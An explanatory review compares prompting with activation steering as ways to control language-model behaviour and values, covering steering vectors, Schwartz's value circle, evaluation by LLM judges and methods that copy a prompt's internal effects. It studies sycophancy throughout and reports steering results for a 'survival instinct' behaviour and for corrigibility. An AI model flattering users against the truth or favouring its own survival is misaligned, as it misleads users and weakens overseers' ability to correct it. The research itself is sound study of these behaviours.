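# Prompting and activation steering compared as ways to control a language model's values and behavior

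## What prompting and activation steering are

Prompting and activation steering both change what a language model writes without changing its weights, the billions of numbers set during training and fixed afterwards. In prompting, someone adds an instruction, a persona description or a few worked examples to the text the model reads, and the model continues from there. Activation steering changes the numbers the model computes while it runs, usually by adding a fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to them. Fine-tuning, which is further training on chosen examples, does change the weights. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) point out in *Steer Like the LLM* that fine-tuning takes more computing, usually needs a lot of human-labeled data, and can undo earlier safety training.

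Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with a user's stated opinion whether or not it is correct, is a convenient example. In *Playing Devil's Advocate*, Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026) gave Gemma 2 27B, an open model from Google, a message in which the user speaks as the philosopher John Locke, defends empiricism and asks for an evaluation. The model first told Mr. Locke that the conversation was an honor, then sided with him.

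An operator who wants less flattery can put an instruction before the message, asking the model to judge the argument on its merits, or add a vector to the model's internal activations. When Kelkar and colleagues added a vector for the role of a skeptic, the reply included "I must respectfully disagree with your complete dismissal of innate knowledge." The vector changed the phrasing, but when the model had to choose between two fixed answers on the same item, its choice did not change. In *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features*, Bohacek, Jain and colleagues (2026) tried both instructions against sycophancy and vectors on the same model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

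### One request through a transformer

These models are all transformers, and the two methods act on a transformer at different places. The model first splits Locke's message into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a starting list of numbers for each one. In Llama 3.1 8B, the list has 4,096 entries. The list then passes through a stack of layers, 32 in this model, and each layer computes something from the list and adds the result back in. The list is always the sum of the starting numbers and everything the layers have added so far. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, prefer to call this running sum the "residual stream". An activation is the value of the residual stream for one token at one layer.

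Every layer makes two additions. Writing h for a token's activation:

- h becomes h + attention(h and the activations of all earlier tokens)
- h becomes h + MLP(h), where the MLP is a small neural network that works on each token separately

Attention is the only step at which information moves between tokens, so prompting depends on it. The course notes *Formulation* (Loftus, Ripa and Troitskii, 2024) go through the operation one token at a time. An attention head, one of several that work in parallel in each layer, turns each activation into three shorter lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. For the current token, it multiplies the query with the key of every token up to that point, converts the results into weights that sum to one, and adds up the values in those proportions. If a head working on the last token of Locke's message puts a weight of 0.8 on "knowledge" and spreads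 the other 0.2 over the rest, most of what it copies into that token's residual stream comes from "knowledge".

The model processes each token using only that token and earlier ones, so an instruction can change how the model processes Locke's message only if it comes before the message. An instruction placed afterward can still affect what follows it.

After the final layer, the model converts the last token's activation into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. It picks one token, appends it to the text, and runs again to produce the next.

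### Where each method enters

Suppose the instruction against flattery goes into the system prompt, the text that comes before the user's first message, and adds perhaps twenty tokens to the start of the sequence. Each of these tokens has its own residual stream, with keys and values at every layer. Through attention, every token of Locke's message and of the reply can draw on those keys and values. The operator chooses the words, but the model's weights determine which later activations shift and how far.

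Steering adds no tokens. Locke's message goes in as before, and at a chosen layer a few lines of code replace the activation h with

h′ = h + αv

where v is the steering vector and α the steering strength. With three numbers in place of thousands, an activation of (0.5, −1.2, 2.0), a vector of (0.1, 0.3, −0.4) and a strength of 2 give (0.7, −0.6, 1.2). Kelkar and colleagues made the addition at every token, at layer 22 of Gemma's 46, with a strength of 2,000. On Qwen 3 32B they worked at layer 32 of 64 and needed only 200, because the activations there are smaller. A negative strength pushes the opposite way, which is how a vector that points toward sycophancy can reduce it.

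Prompting adds token representations, while steering modifies the ones already there, as Zhu and Zhu (2026) put it in *One Token Can Be Enough*. The model then processes both in the same way. A steered activation passes through the remaining layers, and later tokens attend to it just as they would attend to an instruction. Once the reply has opened with a disagreement, the model continues from those words whichever method produced them. The methods do differ in which layers they can affect. For a given text, a vector added at layer 22 leaves the computation below that layer unchanged, whereas a prompt can alter the activations of later tokens from the first layer's attention onward.

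The methods also differ in who can use them. Anyone who can send a model text can prompt it. Steering requires code that changes the model's activations between layers, so only someone who runs the model or controls the servers it runs on can do it. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* calls steering a "white-box" technique, meaning that it requires access to the model's internals. A company can steer its own closed model, as Anthropic's researchers did in 2024 when they strengthened a Golden Gate Bridge feature inside Claude 3 Sonnet and its output turned toward the bridge (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026, *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*). The company's customers can ordinarily only prompt the model. Outside researchers therefore do most of their steering on models whose weights anyone can download, such as Llama, Qwen and Gemma, and the evidence comparing the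 two methods comes mainly from those models.

### Concepts as directions

Adding one fixed vector to thousands of different activations makes sense only if a concept such as skepticism corresponds to roughly the same direction in all of them. This is the linear representation hypothesis: neural networks represent concepts as directions in activation space. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) illustrates it with a picture of the Matterhorn, which would produce an activation lying far along the directions for "tallness", "pyramid", "peak" and perhaps "Matterhorn" itself. In the notation of Zhu and Zhu, an activation is a weighted sum of concept directions plus a remainder:

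h = β₁r₁ + β₂r₂ + … + ε

Each r is a vector of length one, each β measures how much of that concept is present, and ε is whatever the chosen concepts don't capture. Steering along r₁ raises or lowers β₁ and ideally changes nothing else.

The hypothesis is not true of all concepts. Lee and colleagues collect counterexamples, including the days of the week, which GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B represent in a circle. The hypothesis has plenty of support for some concepts, but that evidence does not generalize well across concepts and models. For example, a sentiment direction in one model is no evidence of a sycophancy direction in another. Results also depend on how researchers define the concept. In a small model trained on the board game Othello, simple linear classifiers distinguished black stones from white with only 62 to 75% accuracy, but reached 99% when distinguishing "my stone" from "your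 stone". The best-known mathematical arguments for the hypothesis cover only a model's last layer, while Kelkar and colleagues, like many others, steer in the middle layers.

Most steering research uses the hypothesis as a working assumption, and Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) call it one in *AXBENCH*. A vector that works is some evidence that the assumption holds for that concept, in that model, at that layer, but it doesn't show that the direction is the only one. For example, the skeptic vector and a vector built specifically for sycophancy both reduce sycophancy, even though they are nearly perpendicular in both of Kelkar and colleagues' models.

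### Schwartz's circle of values

Studying values takes more groundwork than studying a single habit like flattery, because a researcher first has to decide which values there are. Several recent studies take their list from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. In his theory of basic human values, values are mental representations of motives, which come from three universal requirements: biological needs, coordination with others, and the survival and welfare of groups. *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction* (Schwartz, 2021) lists the ten original values and the nineteen narrower ones from a later version of the theory. Schwartz arranges the values in a circle, and the rows below follow that order, so the last row borders the first.

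| Value | Goal | Narrower values in the refined version |
|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | Independent thought and action | Thought; action |
| Stimulation | Excitement, novelty, challenge | Unchanged |
| Hedonism | Pleasure for oneself | Unchanged |
| Achievement | Success by social standards | Unchanged |
| Power | Control over people and resources | Dominance; resources |
| Security | Safety and stability | Personal; societal |
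| Conformity | Restraint of impulses that upset others or break rules | Rules; interpersonal |
| Tradition | Respect for inherited customs | Unchanged |
| Benevolence | Welfare of people close to oneself | Dependability; caring |
| Universalism | Tolerance and protection for all people and nature | Concern; nature; tolerance |

The last two of the nineteen values are face (protecting one's public image) and humility. *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values* (2012) tested the longer list on 6,059 people in ten countries and found that the participants distinguished the nineteen values.

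The theory's main prediction is that neighboring values on the circle are compatible, so a single action can serve both, while pursuing a value tends to interfere with those across the circle. *Model vs. User* (2026) builds its test conversations on two such conflicts, self-direction against security and universalism against power. A typical example of the first is deciding whether to leave a stable job. Researchers can also use the circle to check a steering vector, a test they don't have for sycophancy. Steering toward power should raise achievement a little and lower universalism. A vector that changes power alone, or every value at once, has probably not captured power as Schwartz describes it.

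Schwartz measures people's priorities with the Portrait Values Questionnaire. Each item describes a person in a sentence or two, and respondents rate how similar that person is to themselves, from "not like me at all" to "very much like me". For example, "It is important to her to have a good time" is an item for hedonism. One version has 40 items and covers the ten values, and the revised version has 57 and covers all nineteen. Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, show the usual scoring on a scale of 1 to 6. They average a person's ratings for each value, then subtract that person's average across all values. Someone who averages 5 on hedonism and 4 overall scores +1 on hedonism, while someone who rates every item 5 scores 0 on every value, which indicates no priorities among them.

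Researchers now give the questionnaire to language models. Han, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, ask models to choose among the same six worded categories and average the answers over three wordings of the request. However, Schwartz validated the questionnaire on people, and a model that answers "very much like me" to an item about power may still give advice that doesn't reflect that value at all. Han and colleagues therefore also collect free-form answers and responses to dilemmas in which two values conflict. Poole and Jahanbakhsh wrote 1,501 scenarios of this kind, and they report that a quarter of the personal-advice requests in a sample of real chatbot conversations contained such a conflict.

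### How studies score control

Researchers usually score free-text replies with an LLM judge, a second language model that rates each reply against written criteria. In AxBench, the benchmark that Wu and colleagues built on Gemma 2 2B and 9B, the judge gives each reply three scores of 0, 1 or 2, for how well it includes the requested concept, how well it relates to the user's instruction, and how fluent it is. A concept score alone would reward incoherent text that includes the concept. Steering too strongly can make text incoherent. When Kelkar and colleagues pushed Qwen 3 32B too hard along a vector for the role of a pacifist, the model began to repeat "the truth that is the truth".

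AxBench combines the three scores a, b and c using their harmonic mean, 3 / (1/a + 1/b + 1/c), or gives 0 if any score is 0. A low score makes its own fraction large, so it lowers the result more than it would lower an ordinary average.

| Concept | Relevance | Fluency | Ordinary mean | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 1.67 | 1.50 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
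| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1.33 | 0.00 |

The unreadable reply in the last row has a higher ordinary mean than the mediocre one above it, but its harmonic mean is zero. A low score pulls the harmonic mean down sharply even when it isn't exactly zero. On a finer scale, scores of 1.8, 1.8 and 0.2 have an ordinary mean of 1.27 and a harmonic mean of 0.49.

The drawback is that a single number doesn't show what went wrong. A zero can mean gibberish or a fluent reply that ignored the request. Heyman and Vandeputte use one judge to rate the target trait and another to rate coherence, and they adjust the steering strength until coherence reaches a set level before comparing traits. Kelkar and colleagues don't use a judge for their main measure. They offer the model two answers, one matching the user's opinion, and take the logarithm of the ratio between the model's probabilities for them. Probabilities of 0.8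 and 0.2 give about 1.4, and an even split gives 0. They present every question with the answers in both orders, because Gemma has a 93% bias toward the answer labeled A. The measure is exact, but it covers only a choice between two letters, not the tone of a written reply.

It is unclear how far the judges can be trusted. Bohacek and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash sort replies into sycophantic, neutral and rejecting, and it classified 53.9% correctly. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 60.0%, and a simple classifier using Llama's activations reached 98.3%. Some of that gap probably comes from the labels. Each reply was labeled by the instruction Llama had been given when writing it, but Flash rated the supposedly neutral replies an average of 6 on a scale from −10 (extreme rejection) to +10 (extreme sycophancy). Flash still put the replies in nearly the right order, with a rank correlation of 0.89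 between intended and judged sycophancy. Such a judge is safer for ranking two methods than for measuring how sycophantic either one leaves the model. The evidence looks better for Schwartz's values. Poole and Jahanbakhsh cite earlier work in which a language model's labels matched the human consensus more often than individual human annotators' labels did.

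## How a steering vector is built and applied

Most steering vectors are differences in means. A researcher runs the model on examples that show a behavior and on examples that don't, records the activations at one layer, and subtracts one average from the other. The researcher then has to choose a layer and a steering strength, which often takes more work than computing the vector.

### Examples, activations and means

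Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, built their examples from multiple-choice questions. One question asks whether the model consents to being changed so that it uses more slang, with (A) for yes and (B) for no. Answering "A" shows corrigibility, a willingness to accept changes and corrections. The researchers ended one copy of the question with "A" and another with "B", ran both through the model, and recorded the activation at the letter. Because the copies are identical up to that letter, much of what their activations have in common cancels when one is subtracted from the other. Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Sweep Less, Steer More*, reuse these questions and make sure that A matches the behavior as often as B does, because otherwise the vector might encode the letter instead of the behavior.

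Suppose a model's activations had only two numbers. Two examples with the behavior give (3, 1) and (5, 3), and two without it give (1, 1) and (1, 3). The averages are (4, 2) and (1, 2), so the vector is

v = (4, 2) − (1, 2) = (3, 0)

If the model's activation on a new message is (2, 2), steering with a strength of ½ gives

h′ = h + αv = (2, 2) + ½ (3, 0) = (3.5, 2)

The second number varies from example to example, but it averages 2 in both groups, so it is 0 in the vector. This depends on a good choice of examples. If the second number tracks the topic of conversation, and both examples with the behavior happen to share a topic, they might be (3, 3) and (5, 3). The vector would then be (3, 1), and adding it would shift the topic as well as the behavior.

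In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) caused this problem deliberately. For ten AxBench concepts, they compared a balanced set of examples with one that drew about 90% of its examples from a single group of topics. The vector from the skewed set pointed mostly along the topic direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.85 (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular). The steering score fell from 0.565 with the balanced set to 0.306 with the skewed one. Their remedy keeps only the part of the vector along directions in which the target concept's examples vary more than those of other concepts. This raised the score on the skewed set to 0.543, but it requires examples of several other concepts.

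### Layer, strength and position

The subtraction gives a different vector at every layer. Panickssery and colleagues tested each one at strengths of 1 and −1, and found the largest effects around layer 13 in Llama 2 7B Chat and usually at layer 14 or 15 in the 13B version. Examples with and without a behavior became separable about a third of the way through the layers, sometimes abruptly. For refusal in the 7B model, the two groups separated at layer 10 but not at layer 9. However, they compared layers on the held-out test questions, which tends to overstate how well the chosen layer works. Later studies usually choose settings on one set of examples and test them on another. In AxBench, Wu and colleagues used five instructions per concept to choose the strength and another five to score it.

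Steering strengths from different papers are hard to compare because researchers scale their vectors differently. Wu and colleagues scale each vector to length one, then multiply it by the largest activation they found for the concept and by a factor they tune. Xenos and colleagues express the strength as a fraction of the length of the activation they are changing, so a given strength adds a vector of the same relative size at any layer of any model.

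A larger strength is not always better. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) proves for a simplified transformer that as the strength grows, the probability of most tokens rises, peaks and then falls. Tokens unrelated to the target concept peak earlier, so there is a range of strengths in which they become less likely while related tokens are still becoming more likely. Far beyond that range, a few tokens take nearly all the probability, which fits the repetitive text that strongly steered models produce. The proof assumes that each concept has its own separate set of tokens, which is untrue of something like sycophancy, but experiments on eleven language models supported its predictions. In the theory, the peak also varies by prompt, so no single strength is best for every input.

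The last choice is which tokens to steer. Panickssery and colleagues add the vector at every position after the user's prompt, so the model reads the message normally and writes its reply under steering. When a user proposed eating only dessert at every meal, Llama 2 7B called it a great idea with a sycophancy vector at strength 2. At −2, it said it couldn't recommend such a diet. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) describes steering only the last token of the prompt. Its vector is the average difference between prompts in which the user suggests a wrong answer and neutral versions of the same questions. The researchers tried both adding and subtracting the vector on a development set and kept whichever worked better, although one would expect subtracting it to reduce sycophancy.

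### Four papers from 2023

Before 2023, researchers typically found each steering vector by gradient descent, adjusting it step by step until the model produced the text they wanted. Four papers in 2023 made these vectors much easier to obtain.

*Inference-Time Intervention* came first, in June 2023. Li, Patel and colleagues wanted to stop LLaMA models from repeating common misconceptions. For every attention head in LLaMA 7B, they trained a simple classifier, or probe, to tell true answers from false ones using that head's output. The best probe was right 83.3% of the time. They steered only the heads with the most accurate probes, shifting each head's output in the direction from its average on false answers to its average on true ones. On Alpaca, a version of LLaMA fine-tuned to follow instructions, this raised the truthfulness score from 32.5% to 65.1%. They had no theory for how many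 heads to steer or how strongly, so they chose both by trying many values.

*Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, August 2023) introduced Activation Addition, which needs only one pair of prompts. In one example, they subtracted the activations for "Hate" from those for "Love" and added the result to the model's activations while it completed "I hate you because". The steered completion was "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever." A vector built from one pair is noisy, though, and Panickssery and colleagues note that the method did not work consistently across behaviors.

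*Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, October 2023) gave the wider family of methods its name. Zou and colleagues ask a model to consider how much of a concept, such as honesty, a text contains, and record the activation at the end of the question. They then take differences between pairs of activations and use principal component analysis to find the direction along which those differences vary most. Typically, 5 to 128 unlabeled texts are enough. Zou and colleagues also tried operations other than addition, such as projection, which removes the part of an activation that lies along the vector. In the two-number example, projection turns (2, 2) into (0, 2).

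A fixed vector pushes every input in the same direction. Zou and colleagues got stronger control by computing a new vector for each input. They ran the input with two opposing prompts and took the difference between the model's activations, but this adds computation every time someone uses the model.

In December, Panickssery and colleagues introduced contrastive activation addition, which applies Turner and colleagues' subtraction to hundreds of pairs and averages the results. They tested it on chat models that had already been through safety training. Later papers usually cite this work as Rimsky et al. (2024), after the first author's name on the conference version.

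### Vectors from features and from training

Researchers can use a sparse autoencoder to find steering vectors without choosing a behavior first. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a large dictionary of directions, using only a few of them at a time. Each direction is called a feature, and researchers can steer with it as with any other vector. The Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet came from a sparse autoencoder. The researchers clamped this feature, meaning they set it to a fixed high value instead of adding a fixed amount to it.

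Training the autoencoder requires many activations but no labels. A language model then writes a short description of each feature, and someone has to find the feature that controls the desired behavior. Wu and colleagues took AxBench's concepts from such descriptions and found that steering with the matching features worked less well than steering with differences in means. They attribute this partly to the descriptions, which often describe particular words and miss more abstract concepts. Choosing the feature that best detected a concept in labeled examples did not improve the results.

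In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) got much better results from features by selecting and labeling them with a supervised procedure. Their features came close to the AxBench score of LoRA, a lightweight form of fine-tuning. The poor results in AxBench were therefore probably due more to how the features were selected than to the features themselves. But the method was supposed to work without labels, so needing supervision makes it much less appealing.

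Researchers can also train a vector directly. A difference in means captures how two sets of activations differ, but calculating it doesn't test whether adding it to the model's activations will produce the behavior. ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced along with AxBench, trains the vector so that adding it makes responses containing the concept more probable. It uses 144 examples per concept, half of which are such responses. The same vector is also trained to detect the concept, and during training the strength of its detections determines how much of it to add.

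*Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) presents RePS, a method that trains a vector on 72 pairs of responses per concept. Both responses in a pair answer the same instruction, but only the first contains the concept. The vector is trained so that adding it makes the first response more likely than the second, and removing its direction from the activations does the reverse. An earlier method, BiPO, used similar pairs but encouraged the steered model to stay close to the original. RePS drops that restriction because steering is often meant to produce text the original model would almost never write, such as a programming answer that mentions the Golden Gate Bridge. Trained vectors beat differences in means on AxBench, but training them requires gradients, which take more memory and time than running the model on examples.

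Some methods also vary the steering strength. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) reduces it when a prompt's activation is already close to the desired behavior. A separate gate compares the prompt with a reference set. It doesn't reduce steering for familiar prompts, but it weakens steering as prompts become less familiar and switches it off for any prompt more unusual than all those in the set. This avoids pushing the model in a direction that the examples don't support, but it also leaves the model unsteered on those unusual prompts. Heyman and Vandeputte vary the strength from token to token.

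### Vectors that start as prompts

A difference in means requires examples of the behavior, and the easiest way to get them from a chat model is to ask. Chen, Arditi and colleagues automated this in *Persona Vectors* (July 2025). Heyman and Vandeputte ran the same pipeline on Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. For a trait such as sycophancy, it works as follows:

1. Generate 20 questions for training and 20 for evaluation, along with five instructions that ask for the trait and five that ask for its opposite.
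2. Combine each instruction with each training question, which gives 100 prompts for the trait and 100 against it, and sample ten responses to each.
3. Have LLM judges score the 2,000 responses, and discard any that are incoherent or fail to do what the instruction asked.
4. Record the activations on the remaining responses and subtract the average for the opposite from the average for the trait.

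The final vector is applied without any instruction, but its direction comes from what the model wrote when given instructions. If the model can't follow an instruction, step 3 leaves few examples to learn from. But the vector draws only on cases where prompting worked, so it could in principle do better than the prompts used to build it. AxBench also depends on prompting, since GPT-4o mini wrote the responses containing each concept on request. Some vectors don't need prompted responses. Li and colleagues used existing true and false answers, and Panickssery and colleagues only had to attach an answer letter to each question.

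Hundia and colleagues compared three ways to record an activation for a written response, which has no single answer letter to record it at. They used system prompts to produce responses with and without each behavior. Two of the methods remove the system prompt, then either average the activations over all the response tokens or take the activation at the last one. The third keeps the system prompt and takes the activation at the last token before the response. The table gives the behavior scores on Qwen 3.5 9B, on a scale from 0 to 1, at the best layer for each method.

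| Behavior | Average over response | Last response token | Last prompt token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferring immediate rewards | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Corrigibility | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| Hallucination | 0.86 | 0.48 | 0.97 |
| Survival instinct | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.99 |
| Sycophancy | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.92 |

Averaging activations over the response is the most common choice, but on survival instinct it barely improved on the unsteered model's score of 0.39, while the vector from the last prompt token reached 0.99. With only 32 test prompts per behavior, the small differences in the table mean little, but the gap on survival instinct is too large to dismiss. When a study reports that steering fails on some behavior, the cause may be where the researchers recorded the activations.

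### Tuning and fair comparison

Published comparisons often tune the vector much more than the prompt. AxBench tested 14 strengths per concept for every steering method, but its prompting baseline used the prompt a language model wrote for each concept, with no search over alternatives. The RePS paper tried 72 combinations of training settings for RePS and each competing method on Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and 168 on Gemma 3 12B and 27B. A language model wrote the prompts used for comparison, sometimes with worked examples. Xenos and colleagues tuned each steering method separately for every concept and compared it with one short instruction to focus on the concept throughout the response.

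When the prompt has not been optimized, a win for steering is harder to interpret than a win for prompting. Prompting beat the steering methods in AxBench on average without any prompt search, and a better prompt would probably only have widened the gap. Xenos and colleagues' steering method beat the short instruction on emotions, personality traits and truthfulness, but the instruction could clearly have been better, because Gemma 2 9B scored 71.9 on the truthfulness test with it and 79.5 without it.

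Giving both methods the same number of trials wouldn't make the comparison fair, because a prompt can work on the first attempt, while a vector has no default strength and finding one takes at least a few trials. Turner and colleagues acknowledge in the 2025 version of their paper that their method is less convenient than prompting because it requires setting a layer and a strength. Wu (2025), in *On representation steering*, advises researchers to start with a prompting baseline.

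Hundia and colleagues looked for a way to shorten the search. A full sweep in their setup covers 22 layers and five strengths, or 110 steered runs for each behavior. They rank the layers beforehand by how cleanly the training examples separate along the vector, using a measure called d′:

d′ = (distance between the two averages) / √(average of the two variances)

In the two-number example, the examples with the behavior sit at 3 and 5 along the vector, and those without it both sit at 1. The averages are 3 apart and the variances are 1 and 0, which gives a d′ of 3/√0.5, or about 4.2. At another layer, the examples might sit at 1 and 7 with the behavior and at −1 and 3 without it. The averages are still 3 apart, but the groups overlap and d′ drops to about 1.2. The calculation uses activations the researcher has already recorded, so it requires no further runs of the model.

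On multiple-choice questions with Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3.5 9B, steering only at the layer with the highest d′ took five runs and achieved a median of 83% of the improvement available from the full sweep. Trying the top three layers took 15 runs and achieved 97%. For written responses, the results depended on how the researchers had built the vector:

| Where the vector comes from | Top layer (5 runs) | Top three layers (15 runs) |
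|---|---|---|
| Average over response | 89% | 100% |
| Last prompt token | 80% | 99% |
| Last response token | 33% | 90% |

These are medians over 15 combinations of model and behavior, and some cases were much worse. For survival instinct in Llama 3.1 8B, the top three layers scored 0.50 with the averaged vector, compared with 0.76 at the best layer. The ranking also doesn't help choose the steering strength, which still takes five runs at each layer. But the search is short enough that a researcher could easily give prompting the same number of trials by testing five or fifteen wordings on the same validation examples.

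## What a prompt changes inside the model, compared with an added vector

Researchers who add a steering vector know what it changes at the chosen layer, because they picked the vector and its strength, but they have to measure what a prompt changes. Heyman and Vandeputte do this by running the same reply through a model with and without the prompt and subtracting the activations at each token. The differences vary greatly from token to token, so a prompt doesn't act like a constant vector, although a steering method can learn to copy much of this variation.

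### A prompt written as an intervention

Suppose a user complains that traditional holidays have become too commercial, and a steering prompt asks the model to be sycophantic. Heyman and Vandeputte let the model answer under the prompt and keep the reply. They then feed the user's message and that reply back in twice, once with the steering prompt and once without it, and record the activation of every token. For token i of the reply, at a given layer,

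hᵢ(with prompt) = hᵢ(without prompt) + Δᵢ

where Δᵢ is the prompt's effect on that token. The equation has the same form as h′ = h + αv, with Δᵢ in place of αv. It holds for every prompt by definition, since Δᵢ is just the difference between the two activations, so it tells us something only if Δᵢ follows a pattern.

Both runs must use the same reply so that there are matching tokens to subtract. A prompt influences a reply partly through the words the model has already written, and both runs contain those words. If the reply opens with flattery, that opening may make more flattery likely even in the run without the prompt. Δᵢ measures only what the prompt adds beyond this effect.

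At layer 16, Δᵢ includes everything the prompt has changed in layers 1 to 16. To isolate one layer's contribution, Heyman and Vandeputte give that layer the prompted activations from the layer below, but replace the steering prompt's own activations with activations from the unprompted run. In all three models (Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B), some layers contributed almost nothing except on the first few tokens of the question. In eight of nine combinations of model and trait, the layer they used for single-layer steering was the last one with a large contribution or the one right after it. For the two larger models, the steering layer came from Chen, Arditi and colleagues' earlier search for the most effective one. Measuring a prompt's effect might therefore be another way to shorten the search for a steering layer, though nine cases aren't many.

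### Strong shifts on some tokens, hardly any on others

A prompt would be equivalent to a constant vector at some layer if two things were true of its shifts:

- They all lie along one direction z, so that Δᵢ = cᵢz, where cᵢ is a number.
- They all have the same size, so that |Δᵢ| = |Δⱼ| for any two tokens i and j.

If the shifts also pointed the same way along z, every Δᵢ would be the same vector, and adding it at that layer would reproduce the prompt's effect up to that point.

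The assumption of one direction is plausible if the model represents sycophancy as a direction and uses it when following the prompt. The assumption of equal size is false. In Llama 3.2 3B at layer 16, the sycophancy prompts shifted some tokens strongly and barely affected others, and Heyman and Vandeputte saw the same in other models and for other traits. With invented numbers for four tokens, the contrast looks like this:

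| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shift from the prompt | 0.1 | 4.0 | 0.2 | 3.7 | 2.0 |
| Shift from a constant vector | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

The average shifts are equal, but the vector shifts token 1 twenty times as much as the prompt does and token 2 half as much.

The strong shifts tend to fall on sentence markers and on what Heyman and Vandeputte call branching points, where the reply could become more or less sycophantic. After a full stop, the model can praise the user or raise an objection, but halfway through the word "materialism" few continuations are plausible. A constant vector applies the same shift in both places, which may be one reason strong steering makes text incoherent.

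Several earlier methods vary the steering strength from token to token so that the steering direction is equally present in every activation. Heyman and Vandeputte point out that prompts don't produce this uniformity. Varying the strength therefore doesn't by itself make steering more like prompting.

### A steering method that copies the prompt

Their alternative, called Prompt Steering Replacement, predicts a separate strength for each token from the token's own activation:

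h′ᵢ = hᵢ + α λ(hᵢ) z, with λ(hᵢ) = max(0, w·hᵢ + b)

The steering vector z, the weights w and the number b are learned for each behavior and layer, and α still sets the overall strength. With w = (1, −1) and b = 0.5, a token with activation (2, 1) gets λ = 1.5. A token with activation (1, 3) would get −1.5, which the formula raises to 0, so steering does not change its activation.

Predicting the strength this way assumes that a token's activation before steering indicates how strongly the prompt would affect it. Attention gives some reason to expect this, because how much a token takes from the prompt depends partly on its query, which the model computes from the token's activation. In the formula, w is roughly analogous to a key.

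For personality traits, the training replies come from the *Persona Vectors* pipeline, so the replacement is trained only on cases in which the prompt worked. During training, α equals the judge's score for the reply. Because α already accounts for how sycophantic the whole reply should be, λ only has to learn where to steer.

Heyman and Vandeputte try two training objectives. One minimizes the mean squared error between the activations under the replacement and those under the prompt, at the steered layer and every later layer. The other maximizes the probability of the prompted reply, without requiring the activations to match. Matching the activations gave better results for personality traits, and the best all-layer version also scored above prompting on these traits in all three models. For formatting instructions, such as answering without commas, maximizing the probability usually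 worked better.

For several types of formatting instruction, training a replacement barely reduced the squared error, and Heyman and Vandeputte conclude that one direction per layer can't represent what the prompt does in those cases. A replacement can still learn to produce the right output through a different internal computation. They also note that the method covers only single instructions, so it can't yet replace a full system prompt.

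### How closely steering follows a prompt

To see how well each method reproduces a prompt's internal effects, Heyman and Vandeputte compute a relative error:

relative error = |Δᵢ(prompt) − Δᵢ(steering)| / |Δᵢ(prompt)|

A value of 0 means a perfect copy, and a model with no steering scores 1. In the invented example, the constant vector's error is 1.9/0.1 = 19 on token 1 and 2.0/4.0 = 0.5 on token 2. The measure heavily penalizes steering on tokens where the prompt has almost no effect.

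For sycophancy in Llama 3.2 3B, methods that steer a single layer had an average error above 1 at that layer, whether or not their strength was constant. This means they took the activations further from the prompted ones than no steering would have. In later layers their errors fell below 1. By layer 26, the effects of a constant vector added at layer 16 had started to show the prompt's uneven pattern, strong on some tokens and weak on others. Heyman and Vandeputte suggest that later layers partly return the model to its normal way of working. Other traits and models showed similar trends. The error at the steering layer is therefore a weak predictor of how different the final activations will be.

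The replacement that steers every layer and is trained to match activations copied the prompt's activations most closely. For comparison, Heyman and Vandeputte measured how much activations differ between prompts that ask for sycophancy in different words. From layer 10 onward, the replacement's activations were closer to the prompt's than those of the reworded prompts were to each other.

Even so, the learned vectors don't show how the prompt works. A constant vector at each layer, trained on the same objective, also achieved low errors. But at most layers this vector had low cosine similarity with the replacement's, including layers where both methods reproduced the prompted activations well. Each layer's vector also has to compensate for what the other layers do, so very different sets of vectors can produce nearly the same activations.

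### One prompt, many inputs

A constant vector also makes the same change for every input, while a prompt's effect may depend on the input. Cheng and Kriegeskorte's *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior* (2026) compared activations across large sets of texts and images. In one example, Llama 3 8B read each of 1,920 stories twice, once with a question about the topic and once with a question about the emotion. The researchers then looked for a single formula that would turn each story's activation at the last input token under one prompt into its activation under the other.

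They tried five kinds of formula, each more flexible than the one before:

| Formula | What it allows |
|---|---|
| Translation | Adding the same vector to every activation |
| Rigid transformation with uniform scaling | Also rotating or reflecting all the activations together and resizing them by one factor |
| Axis-wise scaling | Also resizing each axis by a different factor |
| Affine | Any linear mixing of the numbers, plus a constant vector |
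| Nonlinear | A small neural network |

A steering vector performs a translation, shifting every activation by the same amount in the same direction. Across three language models and three models that also read images, translation and the rigid transformation together accounted for much of the change between prompts on inputs held back from the fitting. To test whether the formulas captured changes that matter for behavior, Cheng and Kriegeskorte replaced the activation at one layer with the formula's prediction and let the model continue. The two simplest formulas brought the model's answers closer to those it would give under the other prompt. The affine formula brought them closer still, and only it came close to reproducing how the inputs are arranged under the second prompt.

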